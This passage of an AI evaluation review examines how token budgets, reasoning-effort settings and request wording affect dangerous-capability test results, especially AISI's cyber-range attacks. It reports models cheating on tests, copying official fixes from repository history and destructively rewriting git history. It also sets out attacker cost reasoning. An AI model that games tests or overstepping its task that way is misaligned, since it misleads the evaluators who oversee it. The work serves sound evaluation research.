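The two largest gains, on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, are the least certain. The experiment used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so the gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems. The margins on the two averages, 11.0 points for FrontierMath and 10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam, are nearly as large as the gains, which suggests that some models gained a lot and others little.

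AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports a much larger gain for software than the paper does. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The two results are compatible because the paper measures gains from higher starting budgets, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the 25% comes from budgets below those starting points.

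The more realistic starting point depends on the evaluator. The paper started from the upper end of each published range, which for TerminalBench is 7.3 million tokens. That corresponds to the longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. The lower ends are about 930,000 tokens for TerminalBench and 470,000 for SWE-Bench Pro. An evaluator with a budget near the lower end would miss most of the improvement that AISI describes, while one near the upper end would miss very little.

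Raising a cap also doesn't make a model use the extra tokens. Without feedback, only 2% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and none on HealthBench ran out of budget. The others ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts ran out. HealthBench's flat curve is weak evidence of what 10 million tokens of varied work would achieve, because the models settled on an answer long before that. An evaluator who raises the cap for a model that settles early may measure almost the same score as before.

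### Newer models gain more

Between November 2025 and the middle of 2026, AISI found that recent models made better use of large budgets than older ones. On the capture-the-flag tasks, a model's release date had a rank correlation of 0.94 with both its success at 50 million tokens and how steeply its success rose with the token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the later ones generally did. On HealthBench, release date had almost no relationship with either measure.

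McFadyen and colleagues attribute the progress mostly to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less to savings in tokens. A budget adequate for one generation can therefore be too small for the next, even though the newer model often needs fewer tokens on tasks that both can solve. According to AISI, newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

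The extra compute also works better in one long attempt than it used to. McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. At the cap, this raised average success on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and it lowered the scores of the three newest models. With a fixed total budget, an adversary using a recent model for a long technical task may therefore do better with one long attempt than with many short ones.

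### Cyberattacks

Cyber tasks give the clearest evidence that the usual token budgets can hide a dangerous capability. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments with Irregular, a security firm, on private tasks, using models released up to November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens per attempt to 50 million, the most AISI allowed.

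The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the model would succeed about 18% of the time at 10 million tokens. Gaining another 5.4 points after 50 million would require 100 million tokens, and the next 5.4 would require 200 million.

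An adversary can afford these budgets. The average attempt in AISI's experiment cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A criminal with one target pays only for the attempts needed to break into it. Evaluators pay much more because they have to test many tasks several times. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

The largest budget per attempt may still not be the cheapest strategy for that criminal. Irregular measures cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high with a small budget because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, but eventually rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker who can recognize such an attempt would do better to stop it and start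 again.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap affects them first. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI found that the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve a task rose with the time human experts need for it. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed, including those that could finish with more.

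AISI also uses task length for its main measure of progress in cyber capability. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the horizon of frontier models doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

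A larger token budget raises both the estimated horizon and its apparent growth rate. At the frontier, AISI found that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so if the trend is exponential, the horizon doubles in about five-eighths of the time. Applying that ratio to the 4.7-month estimate would be wrong, because that estimate covers a different period.

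These estimates are less certain at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The longest task in AISI's May 2026 description of the suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit for its regular trend partly because the best models succeed so often without it that AISI can't calculate their horizons.

On the same six tasks, a small token budget was sometimes enough to show everything a model could do. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. More compute helps most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and a budget far too small for harder tasks can still measure a model's ability on easier ones accurately.

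### Attacks on whole networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack requires many steps in sequence. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. A newer version later succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version's performance levels off near the maximum as the token budget grows, probably because few steps are left to complete.

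Other models stopped improving much earlier. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they tested on this range, leveled off at a low score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI could not tell from the curves alone whether such models lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Either way, an adversary could not get past the plateau just by paying for more tokens, at least within the budgets tested.

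An attacker could usually afford a large token budget. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its low price was of limited use to an attacker.

The most recent range result is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

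These runs had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI did not compare different budgets in this experiment, but the times show how much a limit would have mattered. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed all twelve. With a limit of 15.4 hours, the same model on the same network would have succeeded in about half the runs.

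Some features of the test made the attack easier than a real one would be. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result applies only to someone who has removed them or never faced them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attacker who needs 15 hours has to avoid detection for that long. A larger token budget doesn't help with that, and the additional activity might make detection more likely.

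Cheating could also account for some of the gains in cyber tests at high token budgets, though how much is unknown. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a longer attempt gives a model more chances to find a shortcut that wouldn't exist on a real network.

### Why biology may be different

How much extra compute helps depends heavily on whether the model can detect its errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing further submissions raised success by 25.2 percentage points with feedback but only 9.3 without it. A model told that its answer is wrong can keep trying, and on this benchmark models continued to improve for 12 or 13 submissions. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Models could run code in both, so they presumably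 had other ways to check their work.

In its cyber tests, AISI told the model when it had completed the task. An attacker would usually also know when they had succeeded, so the high-budget scores are reasonably realistic in this respect.

McFadyen and colleagues consider immediate feedback on correctness less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning than for code or formal proofs. In laboratory biology, errors can take weeks to surface, so a model would rarely get such feedback during the attempt. A biology test that provided it would probably overstate how much extra compute helps an adversary.

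None of the seven benchmarks tests dangerous biology, so HealthBench is the closest comparison. All six models stopped improving within its usual budget of 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat missing knowledge as only one possible explanation. The grading model might miss further improvements, or the test setup might be poorly suited to the task.

Their results with separate attempts also make it unlikely that the models were limited only by a lack of knowledge. When they divided the HealthBench budget among ten attempts, the share of tasks with at least one answer above a fixed threshold rose from 50% to 78%. The models could evidently produce better answers than the ones they gave in a single long attempt. But an adversary would benefit only if they could recognize the best of the ten answers.

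Results on Humanity's Last Exam are another reason not to generalize from HealthBench. Both benchmarks depend on expert knowledge, and the models had no tools on either, but a larger budget raised success on Humanity's Last Exam by 8.3 points even without feedback. An adversary would probably let the model search the web and read papers, which could make further compute more useful in knowledge-heavy work than it was on either benchmark.

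Biology also includes work that a computer can check. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. This is largely a programming task, so extra compute may help as it does with other programming. For biological threats, larger budgets will probably help substantially with computational steps and less with laboratory steps, but no experiment varying the token budget has yet measured either effect directly.

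### What a larger budget cannot show about rationing

In all their main experiments, McFadyen and colleagues varied only the total token budget and kept reasoning effort at a high setting, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. Changing the total budget mostly changes how many steps an agent can take and how many answers it can submit. An allocator that rations by apparent difficulty can also change how much the model reasons at each step, but the experiments did not compare different levels of reasoning effort.

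The evaluators also set the limits themselves. No router chose a model, and each task had only one wording, so nobody measured whether a task that looked easy got less compute than an equally hard one that looked difficult. A gap caused by misjudged difficulty requires four conditions. The budget studies support one of them, that more compute helps, at least for cyberattacks and some technical work. The prices also make it likely that an adversary can obtain that compute. The studies provide no evidence on whether the test runs through an allocator or whether the allocator misjudges the task.

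The closest measure of rationing here is the difference between the answer a model first chose to submit and its later ones. When the software prompted the model to continue, without giving it feedback, the share of attempts with a correct answer rose by 5.3 percentage points on FrontierMath, 8.4 on TerminalBench, 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam and 12.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The SWE-Bench Pro result is the most convincing because models there tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it, so a user could take the last one.

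These models were already working at high effort, yet they often submitted answers they could still improve. A model would do this if it underestimated the task, or if it judged the difficulty correctly but expected another chance to submit. The success rates alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

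## Does the highest effort setting show the most a model can do?

The token-budget experiments kept reasoning effort high and varied how long an agent could keep working. An evaluator who suspects rationing can also raise the effort setting, but testing only at the highest setting can miss tasks the model is able to solve. Higher effort usually raises the average score, though occasionally the average falls, and models fail some tasks at high effort that they solved with less.

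### Gains and losses at each step

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks, varying the effort setting while keeping the tasks, prompts and supporting software the same for each model. The benchmarks were a mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions, TerminalBench 2.1 and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. They tested the four proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, only up to extra-high effort because max would have cost too much. They tested the four open-weight models up to max.

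On the math competition, seven of the eight models had their best average score, or tied it, at the highest setting tested. Scores on agentic tasks rose less consistently with effort. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort but 73 at extra-high, where it solved five tasks it had failed at high and failed eight it had solved. Kimi K3 fell from 80.9% at high to 73.0% at max, and Inkling did best with reasoning switched off. Each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest.

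Some of the extra work was harmful. In one task, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote a repository's history and deleted a commit that the test required, while its lower-effort run passed. Other losses may come from the experiment's limits. A SWE-Bench Pro run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if its fix worked, and TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task. High-effort runs reach both limits sooner, but an attacker with more time or money might not face them.

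### How many of the losses are chance?

Each agentic task ran only once per setting, so a lost task could just be an unlucky run. If effort made no difference to Sol, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would still occur 58% of the time.

Sol's results changed on 13 of 89 tasks, but repeating a run without changing anything can alter about the same share of results. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice with the same prompts. Six successes became failures and nine failures became successes.

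Sun and colleagues checked their findings against public results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run succeeded at the lower level and all four failed at the higher one. Each of the five models they could compare still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve from high to extra-high.

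Even this stricter rule can count a task as lost by chance. If a model solves a task 20% of the time at both effort levels, the task will look lost 24% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so they don't claim that higher effort lowers the probability of success on any particular task.

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026), of the company PointFive, tested two Claude models on 25 hard software tasks. Opus 5 solved 17 tasks at low effort, 18 at high and 16 at extra-high. When they reran the tasks whose results had changed between settings, none of Opus 5's differences between low and extra-high appeared again. Sonnet 5 solved 12, 19 and 17 tasks at the same settings. It gained seven tasks and lost none from low to high, which is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.016). On this evidence, low effort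 can clearly hide ability, but the losses at extra-high effort are mostly unproven.

### Two attempts against one

Instead of always using the highest reasoning setting, Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest, checking the result and retrying at the highest only after a failure. For Sol on TerminalBench, this raised success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%.

However, the policy allows two attempts at a task, while the fixed setting allows only one. Sun and colleagues also calculated the policy's results from existing runs, counting a task as solved if either the lowest-effort or the highest-effort run solved it, so the policy cannot do worse than the highest setting alone.

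They provide a fairer comparison with the DeepSWE results, in which every policy gets up to two attempts.

| Model | Two attempts at the lower level | Lower level, then higher | Two attempts at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 61.5% |

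The two levels are low and extra-high, except for GLM-5.2, where they are high and max. For all five models, two attempts at the higher level solved the most tasks. They also cost the most, at $6.04 per task for Sol compared with $3.80 for starting at low effort. Starting low may make sense for a customer who wants value for money, but an evaluator measuring the most a model can do should make both attempts at the higher level, at least on software tasks like these.

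### What an effort setting changes

Sun and colleagues found that tasks a model solved at every effort level still cost much more at higher levels. For Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, and the number of model calls roughly doubled. If a model fitted its computation closely to each task, an easy task would cost about the same at every level. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier than a budget fitted to difficulty.

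Testing at the highest effort setting is partly reassuring, because it also adds computation on tasks that look easy. But if the setting multiplies the amount a system would otherwise use, it preserves any mistake in that amount. Suppose a system gives a hard task 2,000 tokens when the wording is casual and 32,000 when it is technical. If the highest setting multiplies both by five, the casual version gets 10,000 tokens, still less than a third of what the technical version got before the increase.

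The starting amount of work varies with the task. Weinberger and Hozez found that Sonnet 5 at low effort used almost no thinking tokens and about six turns on simple coding tasks, but about 4,000 thinking tokens and 35 turns on hard ones. Among the hard tasks, it also did more work when the correct fix involved more files, while Opus 5's work had little relation to the number of files. The effort setting therefore seems to scale an amount of work that some models already adjust to the task, though neither experiment tested what happens when a hard task looks easy.

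In Sun and colleagues' experiment, models that chose their own effort level had no consistent advantage over random choice. This makes it plausible that models misjudge difficulty, but the experiment didn't measure that directly. A model could rank tasks correctly by difficulty and still gain nothing from choosing its effort level if extra effort makes little difference to whether it solves them.

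The effort setting is also an unreliable measure of total compute. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off. An evaluator comparing settings needs the token counts for the whole run.

### Higher scores from copied answers

Scores at the highest setting can also overstate what a model can do. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment sometimes includes the repository's full history, which contains the fix the model is supposed to write. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. In one case, it had already worked out a repair from the code, but then found the official fix, copied it over its own file and submitted it.

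Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access. Scores at the highest setting then fell for all eight models, and Sol's score at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Sol and Sonnet 5 no longer scored higher at extra-high than at low.

| Model and environment | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, original | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
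| GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, original | 54.5% | 52.3% | 61.4% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrected | 56.8% | 52.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% |

With 44 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so Sonnet 5's apparent decline in the corrected environment is weak evidence of a real one. Other models still gained substantially from higher effort after the correction. Kimi K3, for example, rose from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at max.

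In a dangerous-capability test, how much copying matters depends on whether a real attacker could also copy the answer. An attacker can look up a published exploit for an old vulnerability, so a model that finds one is giving real help. But an attacker facing a newly discovered flaw in a particular company's network has no published solution to copy. If the model can find a test's answers, running the test at maximum effort may mostly measure how persistently the model searches for them.

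### Where the highest setting helps, and where it doesn't

In several other tests from late 2026, models made large gains across the whole range of effort settings. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data tasks, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved at every step from low to extra-high. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 32.6 to 59.5 points, so a test at low effort would have shown little more than half of its best score. On the 180 spatial tasks in *Mine Odyssey* (2026), Opus 5 improved from 35.0% at low to 50.6% at max, and 6.1 points of that gain came between high and max.

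*SWE-Test* (2026), which measures whether models can discover software vulnerabilities by predicting inputs, is the closest of these tests to a dangerous capability. With feedback, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 25.0% of 60 trials at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, the rates were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. High effort was best in both conditions, and the dip at medium without feedback was a difference of only two trials. The experiment did not test any setting above high.

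In other tests, the top setting added little over the one below it. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 7 of 47 game-development tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at max. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3's success rate across four benchmarks rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high, with no measurable gain at max. Tasks with the same outcome at high and max accounted for 81% of the extra tokens it used at max.

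A flat result can also mean that the test cannot detect a gain. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels because it already had full marks at the default. Noise can hide a difference too. On a particle-physics analysis in *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 averaged 36% at medium effort, 49% at high and 38% at max. But each level had only three runs, and the medium runs ranged from 8% to 89%. Only low effort was clearly worse, with no run above 11%.

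*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has one of the clearest cases of high effort lowering a score. It gave models seven images from inside a simulated physical apparatus and asked which hidden controls someone had operated at each of six steps. An answer counted only if all six steps were right. On the same 200 questions, high effort lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 15.5% to 8.0%, but raised GPT-6.1 Sol's from 59.5% to 74.0%.

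Gemini fell from 31 correct answers to 16, a drop that is probably too large to be chance alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that more reasoning can draw a model's attention to more details in an image without ensuring that it interprets them correctly. Even Sol got worse on some kinds of apparatus. It improved from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a device that shows stress in transparent material. There were ten questions per apparatus, so that fall is a difference of only two questions.

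Higher effort sometimes lowers scores because the run has a step or time limit. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests computer-using agents and allows them 20 steps per attempt. Moving from low to high effort helped five of ten models, made no clear difference to four, and cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate from 13.5% to 3.0%. Gemini got stuck in repetitive reasoning that used up its steps, and it hit the limit in 91.9% of its failures. In Weinberger and Hozez's experiment, all six timeouts occurred at high or extra-high effort. An evaluator who raises effort without relaxing these limits may be replacing one artificial constraint with another.

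### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Researchers have also built tasks to make long reasoning fail. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, then inserted irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer was always two. On the version with probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. Its reasoning often included the simple answer before returning to the irrelevant details.

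Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the natural version, they sampled five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The two methods gave opposite results for Opus 4 on logic puzzles. It became more accurate when asked to reason for longer, but its naturally longer responses were less accurate than its shorter ones. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the natural comparison cannot show that extra reasoning caused the error.

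The counting task is stronger evidence, because accuracy fell under both methods. But the paper tested 2025 models on tasks chosen to expose a weakness, and it found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), however, found equal or lower accuracy with more reasoning in 21 of 36 comparisons on ordinary agent benchmarks. Its "high" setting for Claude models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, far fewer than current models can use. The newer results from *Argo-Bench* and *Mine Odyssey* are a better guide to how high effort affects frontier agents now.

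More reasoning also can't supply a fact the model lacks. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) describes tests by the company FutureSearch on more than 150 web research tasks, in which three of four top models scored the same or worse at higher effort. FutureSearch's explanation was that the models were limited by finding information rather than by reasoning about it. Some biological tasks might have the same limit, in which case better search tools would reveal more of a model's ability than a higher effort setting would.

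### What an evaluator should run

Instead of relying on a single setting, evaluators can count a task as solved if the model solves it at any setting. On TerminalBench, Sol solved 81 of 89 tasks (91%) at either high or extra-high effort, compared with 85% at the better setting alone. The combined score is a useful estimate of what an adversary could obtain, because an adversary can also change the setting.

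The estimate also rises with every extra attempt, whether or not the settings differ. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at each of five settings, at least one of five attempts, one per setting, will succeed 97% of the time. The right comparison is therefore between this mixture of settings and five attempts at the best single setting. If the mixture solves more tasks, varying the effort has revealed capability that retries alone would miss. The DeepSWE results suggest that a mixture often won't solve more, but it could help on tasks where high effort fails repeatedly, as with Gemini's reasoning loops.

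Anthropic advises its customers to run an "effort sweep" on their own evaluations, according to Saxton. For a dangerous-capability test, the sweep could use the dev set that METR recommends, with several runs at each effort level, including max. Choosing the setting on the test set would favor whichever one scored well by chance. Most attempts on the test set should use the chosen setting, with a few at neighboring ones.

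The evaluator should state the effort setting explicitly in every request. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that omitting it means different things for different models, even from the same provider. Limits on time, steps and spending should be at least as generous as the adversary's, and runs that hit them should be repeated with higher limits. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), for example, reran the attempts in which Opus 5.5 ran out of budget at max effort, with twice the budget.

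Counting a task as solved if the model succeeds at any effort setting is reasonable when the adversary can check results, as someone attacking a server can. The average success rate at the best setting is more realistic for someone with several untested laboratory protocols.

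## Does the wording of a request change how much compute it gets?

The system chooses how much to reason partly from the request itself, and an effort setting scales that amount. Rationing could therefore hide a dangerous capability even at a high setting, but only if models or routers misjudge how hard some tasks are, wording alone can cause the misjudgment, and the lost compute lowers success on dangerous tasks. There is fairly detailed evidence on how models judge difficulty, but less on the effect of wording, and nearly all of that comes from harmless questions.

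### How well models judge difficulty

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, moving n disks between three pegs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero. Their reasoning then became shorter, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

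There are two objections to treating this as misjudged difficulty. The first is that some of the puzzles are impossible. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, which the experimenters used for the larger sizes, six or more pairs cannot all cross, so a model that stops early on those is right to stop. The second is that an answer may not fit within the token limit. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and 64,000 tokens would leave fewer than two for each. A model that gives up on listing the moves may have recognized how long the list would be.

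The token limit can't explain all the failures, though. Models began to fail at eight disks, which takes only 255 moves and leaves about 250 tokens per move. More reasoning might not have helped there either. When Shojaee and colleagues supplied the algorithm, so the model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found something similar with ordinary questions. Two models wrote longer answers to moderately harder questions, but often not to the hardest ones. The paper suggests that the models either underestimated how hard these questions were or lacked the knowledge to write a longer answer. This would be a rationing error only if they underestimated the difficulty.

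Some 2026 models also use fewer tokens on the hardest problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts math problems into four difficulty levels. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average fell from 79,100 to 54,800, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 31,300 to 19,900. Across all attempts, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 showed no steady fall in token use as difficulty rose. The paper's simplest explanation is that models abandon each line of reasoning sooner when a problem is hard. Correct solutions above the easiest level were rare, so stopping early may not have lowered these models' scores much.

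Stopping early seems to reduce accuracy most on tasks that a model can solve some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed high on the easiest questions and low on the hardest at almost any reasoning length. On questions that the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as the average correct answer or slightly shorter, and it fell when the reasoning was much shorter or much longer. This comparison uses natural variation in length, so it can't show that length caused the errors, but it suggests that evaluators should worry most about tasks that a model solves only some of the time.

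Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Think How to Think* that reasoning models barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. When asked to rate the difficulty of math questions, the models often confused grade-school problems with competition problems. In one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, the reasoning version's answers were about four times as long as the ordinary version's on both easy and hard math.

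But a model can make all its answers four times longer and still use far more tokens on hard problems. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models that Liu and colleagues studied. The model averaged 13,008 tokens on problems from a competition for strong high-school students and 1,214 on grade-school problems, where it probably wasted some.

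Shojaee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested models that are now old. Work from 2026 mostly finds that reasoning length follows difficulty, at least on average. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared harder and easier versions of arithmetic problems and found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models adjusted their token use to the difficulty at low, medium and high effort, the larger model more accurately. In *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching street-level photographs to maps, Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model reasoned for longer on the items that people took longer to answer. After extra training on the task, small Qwen models were more accurate but reasoned for almost the same length on every item. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to bring out a capability could therefore also change how it rations compute.

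*When2Think* (2026) describes a model trained to decide whether to reason at all. The model used extended reasoning on about 20% of the easiest problems in a standard math set and on more than 70% of the hardest. Its use of reasoning matched difficulty well overall, but it still skipped extended reasoning on a sizable minority of the hardest problems.

### Estimates that change during the work

A model that revises its estimate as it works could recover from a misleading first impression. Tu and colleagues found that models do revise it. After each step of reasoning, they asked the model to rate how difficult the rest of the problem was on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average rating fell as the work progressed. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts a difficulty score from the model's internal state at each step. The score is

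d = [ln(1 + r) − min] / (max − min),

where r is the number of reasoning tokens still to come, and min and max are the smallest and largest values of ln(1 + r) in the data. They fitted the formula to 600 math problems, and its predictions on new problems were accurate in several models.

When the predicted score is low, DyCon makes the model less likely to produce words that typically begin another check. This cut the 7-billion-parameter model's token use by 16% to 39% across six math benchmarks, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. A model's internal state therefore contains enough information to save a good deal of compute with little loss of accuracy.

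The score measures how much reasoning is left, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's own estimate is right. If a model is about to stop too early on a hard problem, r is small and the problem counts as easy. The formula can predict the early stop perfectly without showing that stopping is a mistake.

### A small change in text can multiply the reasoning

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked six reasoning models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The posts shared a format, and the main comparison depended on which slur, if any, each one contained. When both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer than on other pairs, and people doing the same task took 31% longer.

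These small changes to the text altered the decision the model had to make. A racist slur usually settles the question when only one post contains it, but when both contain the same slur, the model has to weigh the topic, the replies and the number of likes. The longer reasoning is therefore mostly evidence that models recognize a harder decision, even on a task with no correct answers. Without correct answers, Davidson could not measure whether the extra reasoning improved accuracy.

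When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, reasoning length had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 with human response time, but for individual pairs the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. Much of this difference comes from noise in how long one person takes on one question. Even so, models could estimate the difficulty of categories of request well and still misjudge particular requests, which matters for a rare dangerous request.

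In five of the six models, reasoning was often either brief or long, with less in between. If models switch between two ways of working, a slight change in wording could greatly change how long they reason about requests near the switching point. But a mixture of easy and hard pairs could produce the same pattern without any switch.

### Calling a question "basic"

*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) is a closer test of wording because it changes only what comes before the question. Kumar and Dobariya used 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, added one of seven openings, from flattering to threatening, and ran each version ten times on four models. The rude opening called the question "basic", and the very rude one called it "trivial".

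| Model | Neutral opening | "Basic" (rude) | "Trivial" (very rude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 270 tokens, 87.8% correct | 223 tokens, 89.0% | 261 tokens, 88.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1,216 tokens, 86.4% | 1,199 tokens, 86.8% | 1,278 tokens, 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 800 tokens, 90.1% | 725 tokens, 87.7% | 798 tokens, 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1,222 tokens, 88.3% | 1,652 tokens, 85.3% | 1,822 tokens, 86.0% |

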